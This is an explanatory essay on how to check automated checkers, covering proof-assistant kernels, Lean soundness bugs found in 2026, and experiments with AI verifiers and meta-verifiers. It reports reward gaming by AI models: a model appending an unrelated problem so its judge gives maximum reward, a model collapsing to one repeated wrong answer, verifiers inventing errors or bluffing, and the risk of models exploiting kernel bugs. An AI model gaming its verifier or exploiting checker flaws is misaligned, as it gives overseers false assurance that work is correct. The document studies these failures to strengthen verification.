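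No wrong matrix can do better than this. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has a nonzero entry somewhere, say $D_{ij}$. The test misses the error only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including

$$(Dr)_i = D_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{k \ne j} D_{ik}\,r_k.$$

Whatever the other random digits are, changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by $D_{ij}$, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A trial therefore misses the error with probability at most one half, and $k$ independent trials all miss it with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a million for $k = 20$. A correct product always passes, so the test has a sensitivity of 1.

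The bound holds for any faulty program because the probability comes from the checker's random digits, not the program's mistakes. Unlike the rule of three, the test therefore needs no representative sample, and it works equally well against common, rare and planted errors. But the program must commit to $C$ before it has access to the digits. If it had access to $r = (1,0)$ in advance, it could put anything in the second column and still pass. The arithmetic must also be exact, since rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when the product is right.

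This is consistent with the earlier result that verdicts alone can't reveal an error rate, because the test uses the definition of matrix multiplication. The test's code could still contain a mistake, but it is only a few lines long and a person can read it.

### Proof kernels

A mathematical proof may likewise take years to find, but once someone has written out every step in a formal language, checking each step is routine. A proof assistant such as Lean or HOL Light therefore lets large and possibly faulty software, including language models, search for a proof, then checks the result with a small program called the kernel. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the rest of the software, because the kernel will reject invalid proofs that the software produces.

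HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code and has ten basic rules of inference. One rule takes the theorems $s = t$ and $t = u$ and returns the theorem $s = u$. OCaml lets the rest of the software create an object of type "theorem" only through the kernel, so even a very long proof consists of applications of these rules, together with a few axioms and definitions.

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When an expression applies this function to an argument, the kernel checks that the argument is a proof of A before it gives the result the type B. It accepts the proof if the type it computes matches the statement. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel also decides whether two expressions count as equal and checks definitions of inductive types. A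 user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members, as zero and "the next number" build the natural numbers. Optional extensions speed up work with numbers and text.

The elaborator, a much larger program than the kernel, translates what people write into the kernel's language and does its own type checking on the way. Carneiro (2024) describes the kernel as a backup plan for bugs in the elaborator.

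### What Gödel's theorem rules out

A kernel is itself a verifier, so it could need checking too. One answer is to prove it correct. In a discussion among Lean users, Carneiro, Song and colleagues (2023) divide this task into an implementation theorem and a consistency theorem. The implementation theorem would show that everything the kernel accepts follows from the rules of Lean's logic. The consistency theorem would show that those rules never lead to a contradiction, which is needed because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

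Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits where someone can prove the consistency theorem. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, can't prove its own consistency. If someone proved in Lean, with no extra axioms, that a kernel which accepts every valid proof never accepts a contradiction, Lean's logic would have proved its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent logic proves everything, including its own consistency.

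This limit doesn't apply to the implementation theorem, because a program can follow a set of rules faithfully whether or not the rules are consistent. Consistency can also be proved in a stronger theory. Carneiro has shown on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. The stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the chain still ends in an assumption, but one about a short list of axioms that mathematicians have studied for decades. It doesn't depend on what any particular prover or judge does.

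Carneiro worries more about the implementation than about the consistency of the logic, because a big program can contain many trivial errors.

### Attempts to verify a checker

In 2006, John Harrison set out to verify HOL Light using HOL Light itself. He dealt with Gödel's limit by changing the strength of the logic. He used the full logic to prove that a version without the axiom of infinity is consistent, then added an axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets to prove the full logic consistent. He verified a detailed model of the kernel's code, but it omitted the rules for introducing new definitions. In 2022, Abrahamsson and colleagues went further with Candle, a version of HOL Light whose correctness proof extends down to the machine code.

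MetaCoq, a similar project for the proof assistant Coq, produced a verified and reasonably efficient type checker. The proof had to assume that every computation in Coq's logic eventually stops, since proving this would also prove that the logic is consistent. The verification work also revealed that Coq's official checker was wrongly rejecting some valid input. A kernel can therefore make both kinds of error, although false acceptance is far more serious.

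Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself so that people can prove theorems in Lean about the checker's code. The verification was only partly complete at the time. Carneiro notes in the published version that the work has already exposed one soundness bug, an error that lets a checker accept an invalid proof. The soundness proof for Lean's logic had still not been formalised in January 2026, according to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*.

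The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs Lean checkers on invalid proofs they should reject and valid ones they should accept. According to its page *Checker "lean4lean"*, Lean4Lean rejects all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 of the 150 valid ones, including a large proof named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. It takes 40 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formal mathematics, while the official kernel takes 34. Carneiro derived Lean4Lean's code directly from the official kernel, so the two probably share some bugs.

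### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean 3's kernel had no reported soundness bugs in its entire release history. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel to handle large numbers quickly and to support more complicated inductive types, and *Lean4Lean* attributes the soundness bugs that followed to features of this kind. Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Coq, another proof assistant, had averaged about one critical bug a year.

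In the summer of 2026, people using language models found several bugs. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of 22 July in the Lean Language Reference, reports that Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The attack requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, so the bug did not make Lean noticeably easier to attack. It also didn't affect people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

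Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which revealed a more serious bug. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when even, or triple it and add one when odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no declared gaps and the kernel accepted it, but the argument was invalid. skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation. Some inductive types refer to themselves inside another type, as when each node of a tree contains a list of nodes. To handle them, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If a parameter appeared in none of the fields, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An author could therefore supply an invalid expression and derive a contradiction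 from it.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers posted a fix within an hour. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could also make comparator accept an invalid proof. The developers describe it as a mistake in the implementation, not in the rules of the logic, which is the kind of failure that worried Carneiro. The elaborator checks the parameters that the kernel failed to check, so ordinary users would not have run into the bug, which required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

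The developers then examined the kernel more widely. *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 10 August 2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five affected users of comparator unless they also ran an independent checker. None of these release notes reports that an accepted theorem turned out to be false, or gives the date a bug entered the kernel.

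A proof assistant can accept a false proof even without a bug in its kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The flaw is outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a string, and it affects every stable version of Lean 4 up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

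These bugs probably matter little for a mathematician trying to write a correct proof, since the known exploits depend on input nobody would write by accident. They matter more for a model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof. In advice to people who claim AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) warned that a model might exploit anything from a careless declaration to a soundness bug, though he thought this had been rare so far.

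### Independent checkers

Lean can export a finished proof to a file that other programs check, and a second kernel helps if it doesn't share the official kernel's bugs. Lean4Lean had the July bug too, because its code for inductive types is translated from the official kernel. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust, did not have it.

Even so, a week-old version of nanoda accepted Kumar's file. That version had an unrelated bug that Jeremy Chen had reported and the developers had fixed a week before the kernel bug became known. The file contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in a place the official kernel didn't check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

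Independent checkers guarantee less against deliberate attacks than against random errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, at random and independently, both would accept only one in a million. That figure doesn't apply to someone who chooses the proof deliberately, because an attacker who knows a bug in each checker may be able to write a single proof that exploits both. A second checker still makes an attack harder, since the attacker needs two bugs instead of one.

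Adding checkers has at least become easy. Breitner (2026) reported that the Lean Kernel Arena had five separate checkers in February 2026. It has since grown to 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in the round that includes Lean 4.35.0. The fastest entry checks Mathlib in about a minute of processor time. Eleven entries give the right verdict on all 247 valid and invalid tests, while nine accept at least one invalid proof.

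Many of the Arena's tests target a particular feature or a known type of mistake, so a perfect score mainly shows that a checker avoids errors somebody has already thought of. Because the tests are not a random sample, the rule of three doesn't apply to them. It would put a checker's false acceptance rate below about 3% after a perfect record on 97 randomly drawn invalid proofs. The best protection against errors nobody has thought of is a proof of the implementation theorem. Such a proof would have exposed the July bug, because the kernel was accepting input that Lean's rules forbid.

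### Whether the statement means what its author intended

Even a perfect kernel checks only the proof of the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. Suppose an author wants to prove something about every negative number $x$ but declares $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number is negative, so the kernel will accept a proof that every such $x$ satisfies $x^2 = 7$. A poor translation can also make a true claim false. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $3 - 5 + 5$ equals 5 instead of 3, and the rule $a - b + b = a$ fails.

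Rute describes a version of the first mistake in which contradictory assumptions come before the theorem, where a reader may overlook them. He also warns about added axioms, each of which he says makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". A computer can list the axioms a theorem depends on, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable and whether the definitions mean what they should. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* makes the same point about its own result, and devotes most of its space to explaining the theorem and its definitions so that readers can judge whether they capture the intended claim.

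The most informative measurement of such errors comes from miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that people translated into formal statements. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh reported that the formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the problems. Some of the differences only made a problem easier, so not all of these statements were false or meaningless. The figure also doesn't give an error rate for research mathematics, where the definitions are longer and fewer people can check them. The evidence there consists of individual cases, such as the extra assumptions that Hansen's team found in the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

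Measuring the rate for a new collection requires trusted labels, as with any judge. Comparing 300 formal statements with the intended claims is less work than reading 300 proofs, but the person doing it must understand both the mathematics and Lean.

Benchmark authors can do some of this checking in advance. In leanprover's *Lean Eval* (2026), they write each formal statement once, and comparator checks submitted proofs against that trusted version. A model can't make a problem easier by changing the statement, although any errors the benchmark authors made remain. If a model also writes the statement, someone has to compare it with the original claim each time. Using a language model for that comparison brings back a judge with an unknown error rate.

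Verified software has the same gap between what someone proved and what users rely on. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes testing lean-zip, a program for compressed files with proofs in Lean, by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. The tests found bugs in two pieces of code that the proofs did not cover. A 156-byte file could trigger a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. lean-zip's archive reader also used a size stated in the file without checking it, so a malicious file could stop the program from working.

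## Experiments that train a verifier of verifiers on expert labels

### DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier and meta-verifier

A kernel can check only formal proofs, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, so developers who want to train a model on proofs in ordinary language need a judge. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues trained both a judge and a meta-verifier on marks from mathematical experts.

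They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and gave a random sample of the proofs to the experts. A complete and rigorous proof received a score of 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap 0. The verifier, also a language model, reads a problem and a proof, lists the errors it finds, and gives a score on the same scale. Its reward during reinforcement learning is

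$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ the expert's. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Nothing in this reward depends on whether the listed errors are real. To close this gap, experts read analyses that the verifier had written and scored their quality, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these scores, using the same kind of reward as before. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating:

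$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The rating is 0 if none of the reported errors is genuine and 0.5 if only some are. It is 1 if all are genuine or if the analysis reports no errors, but drops to 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit the reported errors. A correct score now gets no credit if all the reported errors are invented.

The new reward also changes which response is rewarded most when the verifier can't find an error. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because of a minor error. Under the old reward, the verifier could give the proof 0.5, invent an error and receive a reward of 1. Under the new one, it would receive 0 for this but 0.5 for calling the proof perfect, because that score is off by 0.5 and the meta-verifier has no reported error to reject. This reduces the incentive to invent errors, but the verifier still receives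 half the reward for overlooking a minor error and, as before, nothing for overlooking a fatal one.

The meta-verifier's ratings also help train the model that writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked this model for a proof and an assessment of it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore weighted the reward 76% on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. The reward is 0 if the model presents a wrong proof as correct, 0.24 if it correctly describes a fatal flaw in its own proof, and 1 if the proof is correct and the assessment is accurate.

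### What a rating of 0.96 shows

On proofs set aside for validation, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. Since each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, these averages mean that the share of analyses with some fault fell from between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%.

But the ratings come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. Higher ratings could mean that the verifier stopped inventing errors, or that it learned which invented errors the meta-verifier accepts. *ScalePRM*, by Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), shows how far a reward can diverge from accuracy. They trained a model to solve mathematical problems, with another model's verdicts as the reward. Without strict rules on answer format, the first model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The second model then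 judged the appended problem, so the reward reached its maximum while accuracy on two standard tests fell to nearly zero.

There is no evidence of anything so crude in DeepSeekMath-V2, but a high average rating would not reveal it. The verifier could also have raised the average by reporting fewer errors, because an analysis that reports none normally gets full marks. The unchanged accuracy of its scores makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the verifier could have missed more flaws in bad proofs while making correspondingly fewer false complaints about good ones. Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would show whether this happened, but Shao and colleagues do not report them.

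Experts could test the improvement directly by rating a random sample of analyses from the old and new verifiers without knowing which verifier wrote each one. If the share of faulty analyses really fell from 15% to 4%, about 110 analyses from each version would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The experts had already rated analyses to train the meta-verifier, but the main text gives no figure for how well the meta-verifier's ratings match theirs on new analyses.

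### Labeling new proofs automatically

As the proof-writing model improves, its errors become subtler and take experts longer to find. At first, Shao and colleagues used the verifier to point experts to possible errors. They noticed that checking a reported error is easier than finding one from scratch, and that language models also learn this task from fewer examples. They then automated the labeling:

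1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports an error $m$ times, and a majority of these checks must confirm the analysis.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed error, the proof receives a 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

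For example, with eight analyses and a threshold of $k = 2$, the procedure gives these results:

| Scores in the eight analyses | Confirmed analyses | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Three give 0, five give 1 | Two of those giving 0 | 0 |
| Three give 0, five give 1 | One of those giving 0 | None: discard or ask an expert |
| Three give 0, five give 1 | None | 1 |
| One gives 0, three give 0.5, four give 1 | Only those giving 0.5 | None: discard or ask an expert |

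In the last row, a single unfounded 0 prevents an automatic label, even though three confirmed analyses report a minor error.

The meta-verifier mainly protects correct proofs. Suppose each of the eight analyses of a correct proof has a 10% chance of inventing a fatal error. Without meta-checks, there would be a 19% chance that two or more do, which gives the proof a 0. If the meta-verifier wrongly confirms only one invented error in five, that chance falls to 1%.

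For flawed proofs, much more depends on the verifier. Suppose a proof has one fatal flaw, the verifier reports no other errors, and the meta-verifier confirms 90% of the analyses that find the flaw. If the analyses are independent, the results are:

| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | Label 0 | No label | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

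The meta-verifier can't catch flaws that the verifier misses, because the procedure uses it only on analyses that report an error. Even if it read the other analyses, its instructions would require it to accept any that found nothing wrong, however obvious the errors in the proof. When the verifier misses flaws, the wrong labels go into the training data and reward its next version for missing the same flaws.

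The automatic procedure completely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgments, but the main text doesn't give an agreement rate or the number of proofs checked. Checking the proofs that the procedure labeled 1 would be most informative, since any flaws it missed are in those proofs. If experts found no flaws in 300 randomly chosen proofs with this label, then by the rule of three, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of proofs with the label are flawed.

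### When repeated checks find a flaw

The competition results are better evidence, because experts marked the final proofs. For the hardest problems, the model starts with 64 candidate proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best ones using the reported errors, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. The experts judged that this method fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

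Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for these 20 problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified the real flaws in its other proofs. If no flawed proof passed all 64, then all 20 proofs that passed were correct, which is still consistent with up to 14% of such proofs being wrong. The results on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are weaker evidence because the verifier that graded the proofs had also supplied the model's reward.

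Repeated checks can also work without special training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) prompt an existing model to write a proof, list its errors and revise it. An optional step reviews the list and removes errors that aren't real. The method accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in a row. It solved 5 of the 6 Olympiad problems with each of three models. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed a critical error, and they expect a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. However, they give no quantitative results on the verifier, and the revisions and restarts also contributed to the method's success.

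Whether more runs help depends on why the verifier missed the error. If it misses a flaw with probability $q$ each time, independently, the flaw survives $n$ checks with probability $q^n$:

| Chance of missing the flaw in one check | Survives 8 checks | Survives 64 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | Practically never |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Searching through many proofs makes the last row more important. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate proofs, 10 are correct, 5 have a flaw that the verifier never detects, and 985 have a flaw that it misses half the time. If correct proofs always pass, about 19 proofs pass all eight checks, and just over half of them are correct. After 64 checks, only the 10 correct proofs and the 5 with undetectable flaws remain, so a third of the accepted proofs are wrong, and more checks won't lower that share.

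In DeepSeekMath-V2's search, the same model writes the proofs and checks them. If it treats a false lemma as true, it may use the lemma in a proof and then accept that proof in all 64 checks. A different verifier or a human expert would have a better chance of noticing the error.

When every check must pass, a single invented error is also enough to reject a correct proof. If the verifier invents an error in 2% of its analyses of a correct proof, the proof has an 85% chance of passing eight independent checks, but only a 27% chance of passing 64. Reducing the rate to 0.5% raises the chance of passing 64 checks to 73%. A meta-verifier that lowers this rate therefore makes it practical to run many checks, even though it does not look for missed errors itself.

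### A reward based on an answer key

Kong and colleagues took a different approach to training the verifier that marks proofs for AdvancedMathBench, published in July 2026. Experts annotated about 2,000 proofs, identifying the first fatal error in each, any minor errors before it, and the reasons. As in the benchmark's test of judges, the meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, which uses these annotations as an answer key.

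The meta-verifier gives a reward of 1 for a full match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match, and 0 for the wrong verdict. The difference from DeepSeekMath-V2 is clearest for a proof with a fatal error, assuming that the verifier gives a score of 0 whenever it rejects the proof:

| Verifier's analysis | DeepSeekMath-V2, scores only | DeepSeekMath-V2, with meta-verifier | AdvancedMathBench |
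|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every relevant error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error but misses an earlier minor one | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Finds the fatal error and invents a minor one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rejects the proof only for invented errors | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an answer key, the meta-verifier can penalise missed errors as well as invented ones. Its task is also easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which has to judge whether a reported error is real without an answer key. However, experts have to annotate the flawed proofs used in this training.

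AdvancedMathBench's reward still leaves the verifier some incentive to bluff by rejecting a proof with an invented error. Suppose the verifier can't find an error but estimates that the proof has a fatal flaw with probability $p$. Accepting the proof has an expected reward of $1-p$ and bluffing has one of $p/2$, so bluffing is better once $p$ exceeds two thirds. If the reward depended only on the verdict, bluffing would be better once $p$ exceeded one half. Under DeepSeekMath-V2's combined reward, it would never be better, provided that the meta-verifier recognised the invented error.

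Many of the annotated proofs contain errors. Kong and colleagues had selected difficult proofs for the experts, and found that training on this mix made the verifier reject too many proofs. To balance the data, they had the original models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. Strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 then checked the repairs, and about 1,200 that passed were added to the training data as correct proofs. Some of these labels may be wrong, since both models accept a substantial share of invalid proofs.

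### What each part of the training adds

Kong and colleagues tested the verifier on 94 proofs held out from its training, adding one component at a time. They scored each version by its balanced F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is low if either is low.

| Version of the verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
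| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with the meta-verifier's reward | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepts only if all eight checks pass | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of the meta-verifier's reward, which raised specificity by 4.8 points and left sensitivity nearly unchanged. The repaired proofs had a much larger effect, raising F1 by 12.7 points. This comparison covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the meta-verifier's reward led to better reasons, which was the reward's main purpose.

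Small differences in the table may be due to chance. If the final version gave one verdict per proof, the only counts that match its rates on the 94 proofs are 27 of 34 valid proofs accepted and 51 of 60 invalid ones rejected. The exact 95% confidence intervals would then be about 62% to 91% for sensitivity and 73% to 93% for specificity. A 4.8-point difference in specificity would be about three invalid proofs.

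The last two rows also show how often repeated checks make the same errors. The eight checks unanimously accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15% of the invalid ones. If their errors were independent, they would unanimously accept only 19% of the valid proofs and practically none of the invalid ones. A single check accepted 23% of the invalid proofs, so about two thirds of its false acceptances were on proofs that all eight checks accepted. More runs of the same verifier would probably remove few of these errors.

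The final version scored an F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting and 69.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same proofs. Most of its advantage over GPT-5.5 comes from accepting more of the valid proofs, since GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 63.2% and a specificity of 80.0%. GPT-5.5's sensitivity on the full set of 888 proofs was 78.9%, which suggests the small test set was unusually hard for it. Part of the advantage may also come from the reference solution that the trained verifier receives with each proof when it marks the benchmark.

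Kong and colleagues conclude that the verifier generalises to unseen proofs. They do not claim that it generalises to new problems, and many of its training examples were proofs of the benchmark's own 245 problems. This matters less for the verifier's intended use, which is marking new proofs of those problems, than it would for use on other mathematics.

### A claimed fall in invented errors

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports that verifiers invent errors 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. CAPE is Superficial Labs' method for training models to satisfy written requirements. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, it multiplies together terms for format, score and the meta-verifier's rating.

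The two percentages are weak evidence because Ball does not describe the experiment behind them. The paper doesn't specify how many analyses were examined, who decided which errors were invented, or whether 19% refers to analyses or individual errors. CAPE can also use meta-verification as part of the reward, to remove training examples with invented errors, or to delete reported errors that the meta-verifier rates below a threshold. The figures don't distinguish between these uses.

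If they refer to the last one, we also need to know how many genuine errors the meta-verifier deleted, because a filter that deleted every reported error would reduce invented errors to zero but make the verifier useless. Ball compares eight training and filtering methods, but none of the comparisons removes the meta-verifier. They also cover only tasks such as checking arithmetic and citations, for which CAPE uses fixed rules instead of a trained verifier.

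### Criticism compared with voting

The experiment in *ScalePRM* is much better documented, although it uses no expert labels for training. Rahman and colleagues had a language model mark each step of about 64,000 solutions as correct or incorrect. In their "meta-critique" method, the same model then checks its own marks for missed errors and false complaints, and revises them. The alternative is to mark each solution 16 times and take a majority vote.

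Rahman and colleagues trained two types of smaller verifier on the resulting labels, one that gives only a verdict on each step and one that also gives reasons. They tested both on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts have located the first error, if any. The scores are again harmonic means, here of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on incorrect ones.

| Source of the training labels | Verdicts only | With reasons |
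|---|---|---|
| One set of marks | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Meta-critique improved on a single set of marks by about 2 points, while voting on each step improved on it by 3.6 and 5.9 points. The comparison is uneven because meta-critique calls the model three times per solution and voting calls it 16 times, so meta-critique may be the better choice when model calls are limited. Adding meta-critique to labels that came from a vote raised one score by 0.3 points and lowered the other by 1.3, so it had no clear further benefit.

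These scores measure the labels only indirectly, through the verifiers trained on them. For a direct check, Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps in 75 solutions themselves, without access to the automatic labels. Votes on each step agreed with their marks 89% of the time, and single marks did so 76% of the time. They report no agreement figure for meta-critique.

Voting worked less well when it supplied the reward directly. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the most common answer among its own 16 solutions. At first it learned about as well as a model rewarded for correct answers. After 150 training steps its performance collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

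## Experiments in which models judge judgments without an answer key

The best verifier in the previous section relied heavily on expert annotations. Other researchers have tried to improve judgments by giving a second model only the item and the first model's judgment. Neither model has access to trusted labels while it judges, although the researchers usually hold some back to measure the result. Agreement between models can't establish their error rates without further assumptions, but the second model may still remove some errors, and experiments can measure how many.

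### One model as writer, judge and meta-judge

An early attempt, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), used one model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in all three roles. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them. As meta-judge, it then reads two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the better one. Training pushes the model towards answers that scored well and judgments that won these comparisons. An earlier method, Self-Rewarding, applied this kind of training only to the answers.

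Silva and colleagues report that the win rate of the model's answers rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. But another language model picks the winners on both benchmarks, so these gains also depend on a model's judgment.

The researchers also found that the trained model's judgments correlated better with those of people and of GPT-4. The correlation with people is some evidence that the model became a better judge, though it doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. The correlation with GPT-4 is weaker evidence, because it could also rise if the two models came to share a preference, for example for long answers. The meta-judge did favour longer judgments, and the researchers had to correct for this.

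### Discarding doubtful judgments

A meta-judge can also filter judgments instead of training the judge. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), several language models score each judgment against a list of criteria. The system combines their scores by averaging, voting or discussion, and keeps only judgments above a threshold. The judgments are of items from JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels come from an algorithm instead of human annotators. Silva and colleagues report that the method raised precision, the share of kept judgments that are right, by more than 15% and did 8% better than a single meta-judge.

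The value of such a gain depends on how many verdicts the meta-judge discards. The judge in the earlier example gave 730 right verdicts out of 1,000. A meta-judge that keeps 80% of the right verdicts and 30% of the wrong ones raises precision from 73% to 88%, and 665 verdicts remain. A meta-judge that keeps 10% of the right verdicts and 3.75% of the wrong ones also reaches 88%, but only 83 verdicts remain. A developer collecting training data might accept that loss, but someone who needs a verdict on every item would have to judge the remaining 917 another way.

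Choosing the threshold is also a problem without labeled judgments. The evaluator can't measure the precision at each threshold, and so doesn't know how often a judgment with a score of, say, 4 out of 5 is wrong.

### Whether meta-judges are harder to sway

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested how easily irrelevant changes sway a judge that compares two answers. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them, or added a statement that most people prefer one. They also asked the judge to reason about the task before looking at the answers. They measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each change.

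The meta-judges in this study read several judges' verdicts and reasons. One version selects the best judgment, and the other writes its own. Selecting left the biases about as strong as in a single judge, while writing a new judgment reduced them more.

A debate between two models made the biases worse. A 32-billion-parameter model judging alone gave the same verdict on 77% of one set of pairs after their order was reversed. That share fell to 70% after one round of debate with a copy of the model, and to 59% with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which may explain part of the drop.

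The study shows that a meta-judge can make verdicts more consistent, but not that it makes them more accurate.

### Critiques of critiques

Checking a proof can be easier than writing one, and checking a reported error can be easier than finding it, as the DeepSeekMath-V2 team observed. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ask whether critiquing a critique is easier still. If it is, people might be able to oversee work that they can't assess directly.

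They first tested the idea with 32 college graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two such answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants read the two answers and two critiques of them before they answered. Since the last method uses two answers, two critiques and one final assessment, Wen and colleagues count it as five units of effort and compare it with votes that use about the same total:

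| Accuracy | One answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

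Accuracy rises at every level, and a critique of critiques is on average 16 points more accurate than a single answer. But a vote among five separate answers already gains 11.5 of those points. The second level of criticism adds only 1.6 points on average over a vote among critiques, or one question in 64. A third level, tested on two of the tasks, reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes of equal effort.

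These figures measure whether participants' final answers to the question were right, not whether they assessed the critiques correctly. Participants at higher levels also had more material, which they could have used to solve the question again. The timings are better evidence that the task became easier. Participants at the second level had more to read but took about as long as those who answered directly, and in Chinese reading they took 10 minutes instead of 18.

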